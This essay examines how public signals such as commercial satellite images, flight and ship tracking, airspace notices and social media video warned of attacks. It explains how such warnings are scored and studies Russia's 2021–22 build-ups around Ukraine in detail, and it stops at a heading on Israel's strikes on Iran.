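# Open source indicators as warning of military attack: the track record

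## What the public signals are and how a warning is scored

Open source warning means forecasting a military attack from information that anyone can obtain. This information includes commercial satellite images, the positions that aircraft and ships report by radio, official notices of closed airspace, orders that send diplomats home, and video on social media. Analysts call work on such material open source intelligence, or OSINT. The US intelligence agencies define it as intelligence "derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information", according to *Responding to OSINT*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

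Governments once did almost all of this kind of monitoring. From 1959 to 1972 the United States launched 145 missions of its CORONA spy satellites, which no smaller state could match. American intelligence also ran a National Indications Center, where a staff of 25 sifted reports for signs of a coming war. Some of those signs were visible to anyone on the spot. *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, a once secret article that Thomas Patton wrote for the CIA, mentions lists for embassy staff in Moscow, who might notice closed subway stations or fire engines missing from their usual places, and for travellers looking out of train windows.

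Journalists, academics and hobbyists can now follow a build-up, meaning the gathering of forces, supplies and support within reach of a possible target, while it happens. An open source indicator is any public observation that changes the probability of an attack, such as tanker aircraft crossing the Atlantic. The wars and near-wars since 2021 have given these observers a record that others can check, if they define carefully what counts as a warning. That record also matters to two newer questions, which are whether AI systems can do the monitoring better and whether similar monitoring could reveal a dangerous AI project that its owners wanted to hide.

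### The signals and their weak points

An optical satellite photographs the ground by reflected sunlight. Its resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, and its revisit time is the interval between chances to photograph the same place. The sharpest commercial cameras resolve about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck. Planet Labs, a Californian company with a large fleet of small satellites, photographs nearly all the world's land every day, but at three to four metres, so a tank appears as a smudge two pixels long. *Satellite warriors*, in Photonics Focus, reports that BlackSky, another American firm, can photograph one site up to 15 times between dawn and dusk. None of these cameras work through cloud or in darkness, and they can miss a unit that leaves its camp between two passes.

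A radar satellite can image the ground through cloud and in darkness because it sends out its own radio pulses and builds a picture from the echoes, a technique known as synthetic aperture radar. The best commercial radar images now show details smaller than a metre. Interpreting them takes specialist skill because metal glints, buildings seem to lean, and a row of vehicles may look like a row of bright dots.

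Another weakness of satellite images is that their owners can withhold them. Planet Labs usually releases pictures within hours. In March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, it imposed a 96-hour delay on high-resolution images of the Middle East, and then a two-week delay. AFP's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026) reports that Vantor, the other large American supplier, was also delaying or blocking images. Reuters' *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026) reports that in April the US government asked every imagery provider to withhold pictures of the region indefinitely, and Planet Labs agreed to hold back images dating from 9 March onwards. The restrictions came after the war had begun, so they did not deprive anyone of warning of its opening strikes. But they show that one government can cut off much of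 the commercial supply at once, and it could do so earlier in the next crisis.

Aircraft offer a faster signal. Most airliners, and many military transports and tankers, carry a transmitter that broadcasts their identity, position and height about twice a second. The system, ADS-B, is designed to prevent collisions and is unencrypted, so a hobbyist with a cheap receiver can pick it up. Networks such as Flightradar24, ADS-B Exchange and the OpenSky Network combine data from thousands of these receivers into live maps. Coverage is thinner over oceans and hostile territory because a receiver on the ground needs a clear line to the aircraft. Military crews can also switch the transmitter off, and a forger can broadcast signals for an aircraft that does not exist. Trackers therefore learn more about support aircraft, which share the sky with civil traffic, than about bombers.

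Counting flights is a poor substitute for following particular aircraft. In *Detecting Global Events with Bayesian Changepoint Detection on Flight Data*, Jacobs and Kloo (2023) ran a statistical test for sudden changes in two years of daily departures from four airports around Moscow. They expected a jump around 24 February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, and found none. The test did detect changes in early July 2022, when Russia was stepping up recruitment, and in late September, when it announced a partial mobilisation. Hourly counts produced many false positives, while weekly counts smoothed out every change. The study covered civil traffic, so it doesn't show how much a tracker can learn from named military tankers on known routes.

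Ships have an equivalent in the Automatic Identification System (AIS). International rules require passenger ships, and cargo ships above 300 tons on international voyages, to broadcast their identity, position and course every few seconds when under way. Shore stations and satellites collect the messages, and companies sell access to them. Warships are exempt. Merchant captains sometimes stop broadcasting too, with good reason, since CSIS notes that Houthi forces in Yemen used commercial AIS data in a campaign that hit roughly 50 vessels between November 2023 and June 2024. Missing broadcasts can also be evidence. Ollie Ballinger of University College London trains software to find ships lying side by side at sea in free European radar images, then compares them with the AIS broadcasts and sometimes finds more ships than signals.

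A NOTAM is an official notice to aircrews of hazards or closed airspace. A country's aviation authority publishes it with coordinates, heights and start and end times, and anyone can read it online. Mariners receive similar notices. A notice for a missile test may appear days ahead, and one for an emergency closure only minutes ahead. NOTAMs have some value as warning because a state that fires missiles without one puts airliners at risk. But exercises and weapons tests need the same notices, so most closures have nothing to do with war. An attacker who wants surprise can also delay the notice until the missiles are in the air.

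Embassy evacuations are different because the officials who order them have often read classified assessments. When a foreign ministry orders diplomats' families out of a capital, the public can roughly infer what those assessments concluded without seeing the evidence. But ministries also evacuate because of riots, out of caution after criticism for acting late, or to influence the crisis. Jack Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, a CIA analyst's account of testing probability theory on warning problems, distinguishes evidence that results from an adversary's policy from evidence that may change it. His example is President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against Soviet missiles in Cuba. A naive reader would take them as a sign that missiles were coming, though Kennedy hoped to keep the missiles out. An evacuation can be similarly hard to interpret if it persuades the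 attacker that surprise is lost.

Social media video is the quickest signal and the least systematic. A bystander can film a train loaded with armour and post the clip within minutes. Analysts then try to work out the location from buildings, road signs or the shape of a hill, and the unit from markings on the vehicles. Coverage depends on who happens to be there with a phone. People repost old clips with new captions, and AI-generated clips are now easy to make.

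Specialists seldom rely on one of these sources alone. They use a cheap, broad source to decide where to point a narrow one, which they call tipping and cueing. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar in California, did this on the eve of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when a radar image of vehicles near Belgorod led his team to a traffic jam on Google Maps.

### Capability, intention and date

These signals record equipment and movement, but they do not show whether leaders have decided to attack. Intelligence officers therefore distinguish capability, what a force could do, from intention, what its leaders mean to do with it. Patton conceded that the build-up for a limited attack may be as complete as it will ever be even when political leaders have not decided to attack.

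A build-up is still some evidence of intention, because moving an army is expensive and states rarely mobilise reserves and haul fuel and ammunition to a border for no purpose. But the purpose may be coercion. A leader may assemble an invasion force in the hope that the other side gives way, fully prepared to use it if they do not, and the force looks the same in satellite images whichever way the talks go.

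Predicting the date of an attack is a further problem. Evidence that an attack is likely in the coming weeks or months is called warning of attack, while evidence that it will come within hours or a few days is called warning of timing. The Cold War watchers sorted their indicators by how close they were to an attack, from long-range steps, such as building up particular military capabilities, to the final steps immediately before an assault. The evidence often gets worse as the attack approaches, because the large, slow, visible movements finish early and the remaining steps are orders, briefings and the issue of ammunition, which leave little trace in public.

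Attackers also change their planned dates. Barton Whaley, an American historian of deception, found that of 162 attacks planned for a set day, about 51% went ahead on schedule, 44% were late and 5% were early. Hitler postponed his 1940 offensive in the west about 29 times. A German officer told the Dutch nearly every date, including the right one, and by May they no longer believed him.

Writers on surprise attack have argued for sixty years over why warnings like these fail. Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) examined how the United States could read secret Japanese codes and still be unready on 7 December 1941. She concluded, as RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) summarizes, that officials missed the signals amid the noise, the mass of irrelevant or misleading reports that arrived with them. Nobody could tell the two apart before the attack. In the late 1970s, the political scientist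 Richard Betts shifted attention from the analysts to the leaders who receive their work and may doubt it or find it inconvenient, and he thought some failures were inevitable.

Cynthia Grabo wrote *Warning Intelligence* (1987) after 30 years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense. She advised judging whether an attack is probable and being wary of predicting its date. Public signals bear mainly on Wohlstetter's problem of telling signals from noise, and they may make it worse because they also add noise.

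### Counting hits and false alarms

A yes-or-no warning system has four possible outcomes. A hit is a warning followed by an attack within the stated period, and a false alarm is a warning with no attack in that period. A miss is an attack without a warning, and a correct silence is a period with neither. The table illustrates these outcomes with invented numbers for 10,000 build-ups, 5% of which end in attack. In this example, a signal such as a surge of tanker aircraft appears before 90% of the attacks and in 20% of the other cases.

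| Invented example | Attack follows | No attack follows |
|---|---|---|
| Signal appears | 450 hits | 1,900 false alarms |
| No signal | 50 misses | 7,600 correct silences |

Two measures come straight out of the table:

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms) = 450 / 2,350 ≈ 19%

recall = hits / (hits + misses) = 450 / 500 = 90%

Precision is how often an attack follows a signal such as a tanker surge, which is what a worried reader wants to know. Recall is how often the signal comes before an attack. People often confuse the two, and "tankers surged before nine attacks out of ten" sounds far more alarming than "a 19% chance of war", though both can describe the same signal. Jacobs and Kloo deliberately chose a method for their flight data that favours recall over precision, which is reasonable if a human analyst checks each alert but unwise if alerts go straight to the public.

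The 19% also follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(attack | signal) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.235 ≈ 0.19

The 5% is the base rate, the frequency of attack among comparable build-ups before considering the signal. It largely determines the result. With a base rate of 30%, the same signal would give about 66%. In real crises, usually nobody has measured the base rate.

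Zlotnick used a version of the rule that is easier to do in the head. It multiplies the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if an attack is coming divided by the chance of seeing it if none is. The starting odds are 5 to 95, or 0.053, and the ratio is 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5, so the new odds are 0.237, which is again a probability of 19%. If a second signal of equal strength appears, independent of the tankers, multiplying by 4.5 again raises the odds to 1.07, a probability of about 52%. Waiting for both signals lowers recall, however, because both appear before only 81% of attacks.

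Of the 7,650 build-ups without the signal, 50 (0.7%) ended in attack. In this example, the absence of tankers is more reassuring than their presence is alarming.

### Two trackers, one set of tankers

The jump from 19% to 52% assumes that the signals are independent. Public signals often are not, because many social media posts, newspaper articles and television reports may all trace back to a single home receiver. Suppose two people with separate accounts both report the same tankers. If the second would have posted whenever the first did, whether or not an attack was coming, the second post has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 19%. If the second tracker instead confirms the first in 95% of the cases that end in attack and 90% of the cases that do not (also invented numbers), the probability rises only to 20%.

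*The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, by Charles Fisk, describes an experiment in which the CIA had to avoid counting the same event twice. In September 1969, six analysts were tracking the chance of a Soviet attack on China. The organisers merged the events the analysts thought relevant into one master list, whose entries were meant to be roughly independent of each other. In Fisk's made-up example, one analyst lists a diplomatic probe by Moscow to test American reactions, and another lists a war-related contact between American and Soviet officials. Both are referring to the same event, so the master list would include it only once.

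Separate signals with a common cause are harder to handle than double reporting, which is easy to spot. A government that wants to frighten its neighbour will move tankers, ships and troops together and withdraw its diplomats, just as it would before a war. Zlotnick considered a big power that masses troops after weeks of threats. By then the analyst has already dropped the idea that nothing is going on and is choosing between invasion and extreme pressure short of invasion. Troops at the border fit both almost equally well, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely move, even though the same troops look like proof after an invasion.

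### Scoring a probability, and the value of time

Many forecasters give a probability instead of a flat warning, and the usual measure for them is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On 30 August 1969, Fisk's six analysts were asked how likely a Soviet attack was during September, and they answered 20%, 20%, 25%, 35%, 40% and 85%. No attack came, so the two lowest forecasts score 0.04 each and the highest scores 0.72.

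One quiet month favours anyone who leans towards peace, so the cautious analysts' better scores don't show that they understood Moscow better. A person who answered 0% without reading a single report would have beaten all six. Always answering 0% also scores well over long runs when attacks are rare. In the invented example, a forecaster who says 0% for every build-up scores 0.05, which looks very good. One who always quotes the 5% base rate scores 0.0475, and one who uses the tanker signal properly scores 0.041. The sensible comparison is with the base-rate forecast, whose error the signal reduces by about 13%.

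None of these measures accounts for lead time, the interval between a warning and the event or the first news report of it. A correct alert ten minutes before missiles land counts as a hit but is of little use to a family deciding whether to leave the city. Waiting usually improves the evidence but shortens the lead time, and *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a mathematical study of Pearl Harbor, treats the analyst's problem as a choice between alerting now and learning more. Lead time is also easy to inflate. A commentator who predicts war every month can claim a very long lead time when war comes, unless each prediction has an expiry date.

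### Remembered successes

Popular writing about open source warning tends to list the occasions when it worked. Such a list cannot give a precision figure because it leaves out the false alarms. An account with 12 famous hits has a precision of 80% if it raised the alarm 15 times, but 4% if it raised the alarm 300 times. Starting from a list of wars and searching backwards for signals also leaves out the false alarms, and a diligent searcher will nearly always find something. This method can give a rough figure for recall, provided the searcher fixed in advance what would count as a signal.

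The record of government warning has the opposite bias. Failures lead to official inquiries and books, while successes, as Grabo pointed out, may go unnoticed. Comparing the best-known successes of amateurs with the best-known failures of agencies would therefore make the amateurs look better than they are and the agencies look worse.

Zlotnick saw two imperfect ways to avoid hindsight. Analysts can replay old crises using only the evidence available at the time, weighted as people weighted it then. They can also forecast live, which removes hindsight but is slow, because next week usually resembles this week and interesting cases are few. Both methods require a definition of a warning, which is hard to settle. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, from the US Army War College, describes officers who spent 90 minutes trying to define an unambiguous warning and could not agree.

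A single verdict of success or failure oversimplifies a real case. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, proposes grading official warnings by degree on the quality of the analysis, whether it reached the right people, and whether they listened. Public signals can be graded in a similar way on narrower questions: whether observers expected an attack at all, whether they knew the date, how far in advance they knew or expected it, and what a careful person could have concluded using only what was public at the time.

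## Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2021–22

Russia massed an army near Ukraine twice within a year. The first build-up, in March and April 2021, ended when the defence minister ordered the troops back to their bases. The second began that autumn and ended in the invasion of 24 February 2022. Both involved the same border and many of the same units, and people without access to classified information followed both closely. Comparing the two tests public signals more fairly than studying the invasion alone, because an indicator that appeared both times could hardly have shown which build-up would lead to war.

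### Spring 2021

In 2014 Russia annexed Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula in the Black Sea, and began backing separatists in the Donbas, an industrial region in eastern Ukraine, whom it was still backing in 2021. In March 2021 it began moving much of one army from Siberia to the Voronezh region, which borders Ukraine north of the Donbas, and parts of another from the Caucasus to Crimea. Residents filmed the trains and convoys and posted scores of clips online.

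The Conflict Intelligence Team, a group of Russian investigators who work from public material, used those clips to find out where the Siberian troops were going. They identified two unloading stations near the city of Voronezh using a website that tracks railway wagons. In one TikTok clip, the trailers' number plates had codes belonging to the military district that covers Siberia, and the team matched the background to one of the stations on Google Street View. They then found online complaints from residents about constant convoys, felled trees and sentries beside their houses. The places the residents named led towards a training ground called Pogonovo. Journalists at Bellingcat and the New York Times soon obtained satellite images of tents and hundreds of vehicles there.

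The camp held much of what an attacking force would need. The defence intelligence company Janes (2021) identified tanks, heavy rocket launchers, Iskander ballistic missiles and a field hospital in the area. CSIS's *Unpacking the Russian Troop Buildup along Ukraine's Border* (2021) includes satellite images from 10 April that show two motorised rifle brigades and the hospital. Rob Lee (2021), in *Why Did the Kremlin Mass Its Forces Near Ukraine*, also listed mine-clearing vehicles and very heavy guns, equipment he would expect to see before an assault on fortified lines. Landing ships from the Baltic, the Arctic and the Caspian joined the exercise in Crimea, where more than 2,000 paratroopers jumped from 40 transport aircraft.

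Even so, the better-informed observers did not forecast an invasion. US intelligence officials pointed to a lack of field hospitals and of stocks of spare parts and ammunition, and on 15 April General Tod Wolters, the American commander in Europe, called the risk over the following weeks "low to medium". The CSIS analysts estimated that a brigade at Pogonovo would need fresh supplies every one or two days in combat, and saw no sign of the support needed for a long campaign. Michael Kofman (2021), an American specialist on the Russian armed forces, wrote on 3 April that the deployments did not look like a regular exercise, or necessarily like the start of an offensive, and called them coercive diplomacy. The Conflict Intelligence Team thought the Voronezh camp was placed for an offensive because it faced territory that Kyiv controlled, but added that a government wanting only to frighten Kyiv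 and Washington would choose the same place.

The troop totals in the news made Russia's buildup in spring 2021 look larger than it was. Mykola Bielieskov, a Ukrainian defence researcher, wrote in *The Russian and Ukrainian Spring 2021 War Scare* (CSIS, 2021) that almost 87,000 Russian troops were stationed near the border before the buildup. The widely quoted total of 100,000 to 120,000 therefore implied an increase of 13,000 to 33,000. Sergei Shoigu, Russia's defence minister, announced the withdrawal on 22 April, but by Ukrainian estimates only about 12,000 troops had left by June. The Siberian army's equipment stayed at Pogonovo, officially to await an exercise in September.

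Predictions of an invasion within weeks were false alarms. The build-up itself is harder to dismiss, because some of its tanks were still within reach of Ukraine when the next build-up began.

### The second build-up

The large Zapad exercise took place in September. Most of the equipment left at Pogonovo took no part in it and did not return to Siberia afterwards. Rob Lee argued in *Moscow's Compellence Strategy* (2022) that this showed the official explanation to be false. The equipment went instead to Yelnya, in western Russia near Belarus. Units of the 1st Guards Tank Army, which is based around Moscow, replaced it at Pogonovo from November, and units from the St Petersburg area reached Kursk in December. In *When Russia Went to War* (2022), Konrad Muzyka, a defence analyst whose consultancy tracks the Russian army, regarded a new regiment at Valuyki, near the border, as a key sign of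 intent because Russia had equipped it with weapons and vehicles from storage.

In January trains began carrying troops from Russia's Far East to Belarus, some of them to camps a few kilometres from the border north of Kyiv. Moscow and Minsk said the troops were there for a joint exercise, Allied Resolve. Muzyka compared it with a 1968 exercise that brought Warsaw Pact forces into Czechoslovakia before the invasion that August. Soldiers and their relatives said online that the men expected to stay in Belarus for months.

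The table compares the two build-ups, using the work of Lee, Muzyka, Bielieskov and the Conflict Intelligence Team. Its unit is the battalion tactical group, a temporary formation of about 800 soldiers with its own artillery and air defence.

| Publicly visible | Spring 2021 | Autumn 2021 to February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Battalion tactical groups near Ukraine | 48 by American estimates, over 56 expected by Ukraine | About 54–60 in mid-January, 100–120 in February |
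| Main places reinforced | Crimea and Voronezh | Also Yelnya, Bryansk, Kursk, Belgorod and southern Belarus |
| Field hospitals | Near Voronezh | Crimea and, by 21 February, Belgorod |
| Landing ships | Arrivals from the Baltic, Northern and Caspian fleets | 11 large ships in the Black Sea, six of them from the Baltic and Northern fleets |
| National Guard, used for policing | No comparable deployment reported | In nearly every Russian region bordering Ukraine |
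| Secrecy | Movements in plain view | Night moves, rotation between camps, blocked rail-tracking websites |
| Demands | Vague "red lines" | Specific demands with a short deadline |

Some of the indicators that amateur watchers valued most were poor guides. Landing ships came to the Black Sea in both buildups. A field hospital also appeared in both, although American officials had cited a lack of them in April, so checking only whether one was present would have been misleading. Battalion counts were no better until late in the winter. According to T-Intelligence (2022), a blog on military affairs, Muzyka's firm counted 54 groups on 17 January and Kofman estimated 55 to 60 two days earlier, about the same as in April.

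On 18 January, five weeks before the attack, Lee identified the more useful differences from the spring build-up. Many of the reinforcements in the spring had gone to Crimea, but now a significant share of the force was north and north-east of Ukraine, on the shortest routes to Kyiv. Russia was hiding the kind of movements it had earlier left visible, which makes little sense if the only purpose is to frighten. It had also made public demands that NATO would almost certainly refuse, so backing down would damage its credibility.

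Kofman (2022), in *Putin's Wager in Russia's Standoff with the West*, noted on 24 January that Russia had mostly sent equipment, which can stand in a field for months while its crews stay at home. Soldiers could join it within days, so he expected no further strategic warning before an offensive. He was nearly right, as the last steps were visible but quick. By 3 February, Janes (2022) was recording more daily sightings of equipment on the move than at any time since October. Around the middle of the month, units left their assembly areas for positions closer to the border, and aircraft and helicopters arrived.

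On 13 February the Conflict Intelligence Team (2022) published a review of every sector of the front. The review also covered the National Guard, whose riot vehicles and police units would be of little use in a raid but necessary for holding towns. The team concluded that Russia would be ready for a large offensive within days. They also wrote that if the build-up was a bluff, it was "indistinguishable" from real preparations.

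Muzyka was firmer in July, when he called the attack predictable in hindsight and thought the build-up too large to be meant only as pressure. The February wording is the better guide to what the public evidence could support at the time.

### Similar evidence, different conclusions

Several independent analysts were worried by November 2021. On 22 November, Kimmage and Kofman (2021) warned in *Russia Won't Let Ukraine Go Without a Fight* that Moscow might not be bluffing this time. The same week, Muzyka called an attack "a real possibility". By 24 January 2022, Kofman considered a large war likely within weeks. He expected Russia to advance from several directions, encircle Kyiv and try to install a friendly government. He discounted smaller operations because none would give Moscow lasting control over Ukraine's choices.

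Lee read much the same deployments as preparation for a shorter operation. He thought the most likely ground operation was a drive to destroy Ukrainian units east of the Dnieper, perhaps followed by a planned withdrawal after a week or two. Critical Threats' *Putin's Likely Course of Action in Ukraine* (2022), published on 27 January, rated an air and missile campaign significantly more likely than an invasion to take Kyiv and other big cities. Lee and Critical Threats both warned of an attack but underestimated its scale.

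Many others expected no full invasion. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, a later survey of expert forecasts, found that most of them thought a calculating leader would hold back because occupation would be bloody, sanctions would be severe and the war might endanger Putin's rule. The researchers had thought so too. They concluded that the experts were right about the costs and about how much evidence of them Moscow had, but underestimated Putin's appetite for risk and the Russian leadership's capacity to misjudge its prospects.

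A Ukrainian group led by a former defence minister, Andriy Zagorodnyuk, gave the most detailed military argument that a full-scale invasion was unlikely. In *How likely is large-scale war in Ukraine*, Zagorodnyuk, Frolova and Pavliuchyk counted about 127,000 Russian troops on 23 January, no more than the previous April, and argued that taking and holding the country would require several hundred thousand. They saw no strategic reserves and no evidence that Russia's medical units were ready. They correctly wrote that a large operation could not start for two or three weeks, but wrongly judged a full-scale invasion unlikely in 2022. Even so, they urged Ukraine to give the defence of Kyiv the highest priority.

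Clingendael Spectator's *Misreading signs of Putin's war preparation in Ukraine* (2022), a Dutch commentary, argued that moves Russia made once tension was high could not confirm the earlier claim that it was already planning an offensive. The objection is fair, since a country that feels threatened may also send reinforcements. It is weaker for the troops Russia sent from the Pacific coast to camps north of Kyiv, because Ukraine was in no position to threaten those camps.

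Governments were also divided. *Road to war* (Harris, DeYoung and colleagues, 2022), a Washington Post reconstruction, describes the American government struggling to convince its allies and President Volodymyr Zelensky. Only Britain and the Baltic states fully accepted the warning, according to LRT's summary of the findings, *Only Brits and Balts were onboard* (2022). A passage reproduced in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Road to War* (2022) attributes French and German doubts partly to memories of how emphatic Washington had been about Iraq's weapons. Some officials also thought Washington had just overrated the staying power of the Afghan government. They disputed the American reading of Putin's intentions, so more pictures of tanks would not have settled the disagreement.

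Ukraine's position is harder to interpret because its government may not have believed what it said in public. Kofman reported rumours that Zelensky thought Russia was bluffing and suspected Washington of exaggerating to force concessions from him. But any government in his position had other reasons to sound calm, since talk of war was hurting the economy and Moscow could have used a general mobilisation as an excuse to attack.

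### What Washington and London disclosed

The American case rested on evidence about Russia's intentions rather than on commercial satellite images. US intelligence had penetrated Russia's political leadership, spy agencies and armed forces, according to Espreso's *Five takeaways from The Post's examination of the road to war* (2022), and President Biden received a briefing on Putin's preparations in October 2021.

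The American and British governments then published part of what they knew. On 3 December the Washington Post obtained an unclassified American document that, according to Kern (2021), combined satellite photographs of four areas near Ukraine with an account of Russian plans for a multi-front offensive. Russia had about 70,000 troops in place, and the plans called for up to 175,000. In January Britain accused Moscow of plotting to install a pro-Russian leader in Kyiv. In early February American officials said that Russia had about 70% of the combat power it wanted for a full invasion (Reuters, *Russian forces at 70% of level needed for full Ukraine invasion*, 2022). On 18 February Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to attack.

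These disclosures make it hard to judge open source analysis separately, because some of it relied on official information. Lee and Kofman both used official projections of how large the force might become. *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022* (2021), a question the RAND Forecasting Initiative put to a crowd of forecasters, opens with the American claim about 175,000 troops. Even the commercial images were not wholly independent. Jeffrey Lewis, the California arms control scholar, told SpaceNews that the Biden administration had encouraged the release of commercial pictures with annotations that analysts like him could check.

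Muzyka has the best claim to independence. He says he followed the whole build-up to 23 February from open sources alone, and his November warning came more than a week before the leaked document. Some official alarm came before it, however. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) noted that month that Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, had already suggested Russia might be laying a trap for Ukraine.

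Public evidence alone could show where the units were, what they were equipped to do and how close they were to being ready. Information about the existence of a plan, its intended size and Putin's decision came from governments. The two kinds of evidence strengthened each other, because anyone could confirm that the troops were where Washington said they were, but outsiders could not check whether Putin had decided to go to war.

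### The forecasts, with dates

Metaculus, a website that combines many volunteers' probability estimates, asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) gives five figures from its forecast, shown here with information that had recently become public.

| Date | Probability | Recent public news |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2021 | 35% | American document on Russian plans |
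| 18 January 2022 | 52% | Far Eastern units on trains heading west |
| 12 February | 65% | Sharper American warnings |
| 19 February | 75% | Biden's statement that Putin had decided |
| 22 February | 89% | Putin's order sending troops into the Donbas |

The forecast rose above 50% 37 days before the invasion, when many experts still called a full attack unlikely. The five probabilities have an average Brier score of 0.17, while a constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. But the question covered any invasion of new Ukrainian territory, so a limited push in the Donbas would also have counted.

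The record also depends on which figures one chooses. Metaculus described a steady rise in its forecast, but *Ukraine Warcasting* (2022), an Astral Codex Ten blog post that compared forecasts after the invasion, gives the Metaculus forecast as 44% around the end of January, lower than two weeks earlier. Metaculus also published two versions of its forecast. Around 18 February, according to *900 Forecasters on Whether Russia Will Invade Ukraine*, the unweighted median of its users' forecasts was 79%, while a version that gave more weight to users with good track records was 65%. The five published figures come from the unweighted version, which did better here.

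Good Judgment, a company that grew out of research on unusually accurate forecasters, runs a public site where 377 participants forecast whether NATO or one of its members would accuse Russia of invading. Good Judgment Open's *Between 30 December 2021 and 31 May 2022* (2021) lists a final forecast of 100% for the outcome that happened, but the question closed after the attack began, so this figure is not evidence of foresight. Astral Codex Ten rated Metaculus somewhat above Good Judgment's selected forecasters, but noted that the sites had asked different questions.

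In mid-February, a chart of the main forecasting sites showed the chance of an invasion at about 48% to 60%. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* noted a big jump on the Friday when Washington made its warnings more urgent, though the blogger could not tell what the new evidence was. Some forecasters were evidently relying on the US government's access to secret intelligence. Two smaller markets were lower, with Manifold, which uses play money, at 36% and Insight Prediction, which uses real money, at 22%. Insight Prediction had reached only 78% on the eve of war.

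### The last hours

Public sources gave a rough window for the attack but not the date. Lee suggested in January that Moscow would probably wait until the Beijing Winter Olympics closed on 20 February, the day the exercise in Belarus was due to end. Many news reports named 16 February, but no attack came that day. Russia twice announced troop withdrawals, and both times the number of troops near Ukraine kept growing.

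On 21 February Putin recognised the two separatist "republics" in the Donbas as independent states and ordered troops in as "peacekeepers". The next day he extended the recognition to land that Ukraine still held, while insisting he was still open to diplomacy. On the 23rd Russia withdrew the staff of its diplomatic missions in Ukraine. Anyone reading the news therefore knew that Russian troops were going into the Donbas, but not whether or when they would attack the rest of the country.

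Lewis's students at the Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California, were watching Belgorod, a Russian city north of Kharkiv and well away from the Donbas. One of them, Tricia White, described in *The day Middlebury graduate students detected the start of the Russia-Ukraine war* (2022) how her colleague Steven De La Fuente noticed a Russian unit on 22 February in a radar image from Capella Space, an American satellite company. The unit's vehicles stood in formation just off the highway, ready to drive, rather than setting up camp. Following a tip, White found a TikTok video of the same unit, with many armoured vehicles.

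On the afternoon of the 23rd in California, another student, John Ford, opened Google Maps to see whether military movements were disrupting traffic. A little after 5 p.m., the middle of the night in Belgorod, he reported a traffic jam exactly where the unit had been. The students hesitated to say that a war had started, but Lewis was already telling people by phone that the invasion was beginning. He then posted the map with the time, 3:15 in the morning, and the words "Someone's on the move." The jam moved slowly south to the border and disappeared there. About an hour after Ford first saw it, by White's account, Putin announced a "special military operation" on television, and the students saw explosions on live video from Ukrainian cities.

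Lewis told Musumeci (2022), in *A California professor says he spotted Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, that he thought the slow signals on the map came from civilians held up at roadblocks. He assumed the troops had orders to keep their phones switched off, so the map was probably not detecting them.

Accounts differ on the timing. Vice's *Google Maps Live Traffic Showed the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* puts Putin's announcement hours before the traffic jam, apparently confusing the speech with his earlier orders on the Donbas. Musumeci's article gives 3:15 as Belgorod time. But shortly after 5 p.m. in California was shortly after 3 a.m. in Kyiv and 4 a.m. in Belgorod, so White's account fits only if Lewis was using Ukrainian time. Putin's speech went out at about 6 a.m. in Moscow, which is in the same time zone as Belgorod. The warning therefore came between one and two hours before the speech,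 or nearly three if Musumeci is right.

The traffic jam gave real warning of the attack's timing, and its location mattered as much as the hour, because Putin's announced deployment to the Donbas could not explain an armoured column driving towards Kharkiv. But the team could interpret the jam only because it already knew which unit was parked beside that road. Lewis made this point himself, and recalled a year later that the radar image alone had not persuaded the many sceptics. Nobody has counted how often night-time traffic jams near Russian garrisons are caused by roadworks.

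### Wrong about the war itself

Most people who foresaw the invasion, and many governments, expected Russia to win quickly. Trofimov (2024), in *How the best chance to win the Ukraine war was lost*, wrote that nobody in Washington and most European capitals expected Ukraine to survive. Ten days before the invasion, forecasters put the chance of Russia taking Kyiv, if it invaded, at only about 30%. On the first day of the war, Metaculus forecasters gave the city as much as a 90% chance of falling by 1 April. The estimate dropped to 69% by 28 February and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), to 14% by 14 March. Kyiv did not fall, so the opening of the war made forecasters' judgement worse for a time.

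Public sources had shown Russia's equipment in great detail but gave much less evidence of how well Russia would use it. Kofman warned that Moscow might overestimate its welcome in Ukraine and underestimate Ukraine's army, but he also wrote that Russia could do "almost anything" there militarily. The Conflict Intelligence Team considered Russia's superiority in aircraft and missiles perhaps its most serious advantage.

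Russia's forces were widely dispersed, a weakness that was visible before the invasion. The team's review of 13 February mapped separate groups in Belarus, Bryansk, Kursk, Belgorod, Rostov and Crimea, and Muzyka later blamed the Russian general staff for spreading its forces along the entire border. Edward Luttwak, an American strategist, argued before the war that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine and that Putin therefore would not try. Zagorodnyuk's group reasoned in much the same way. This reasoning was a poor guide to whether Russia would attack, but it predicted fairly well how the invasion would go.

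## The strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the raid on Venezuela in January 2026

Preparations for an air attack are easier to conceal than the army Russia massed around Ukraine, because most of the aircraft can stay at their normal bases until the last night. Some tankers and fighters have to move early, but a government would also send them to frighten an enemy or to protect its own troops.

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran, and in January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Both times the public could follow the preparations but did not know the exact hour of the attack. Before the bombing of Iran, American planners also laid a false trail for people tracking their aircraft.

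### Israel's attack on Iran

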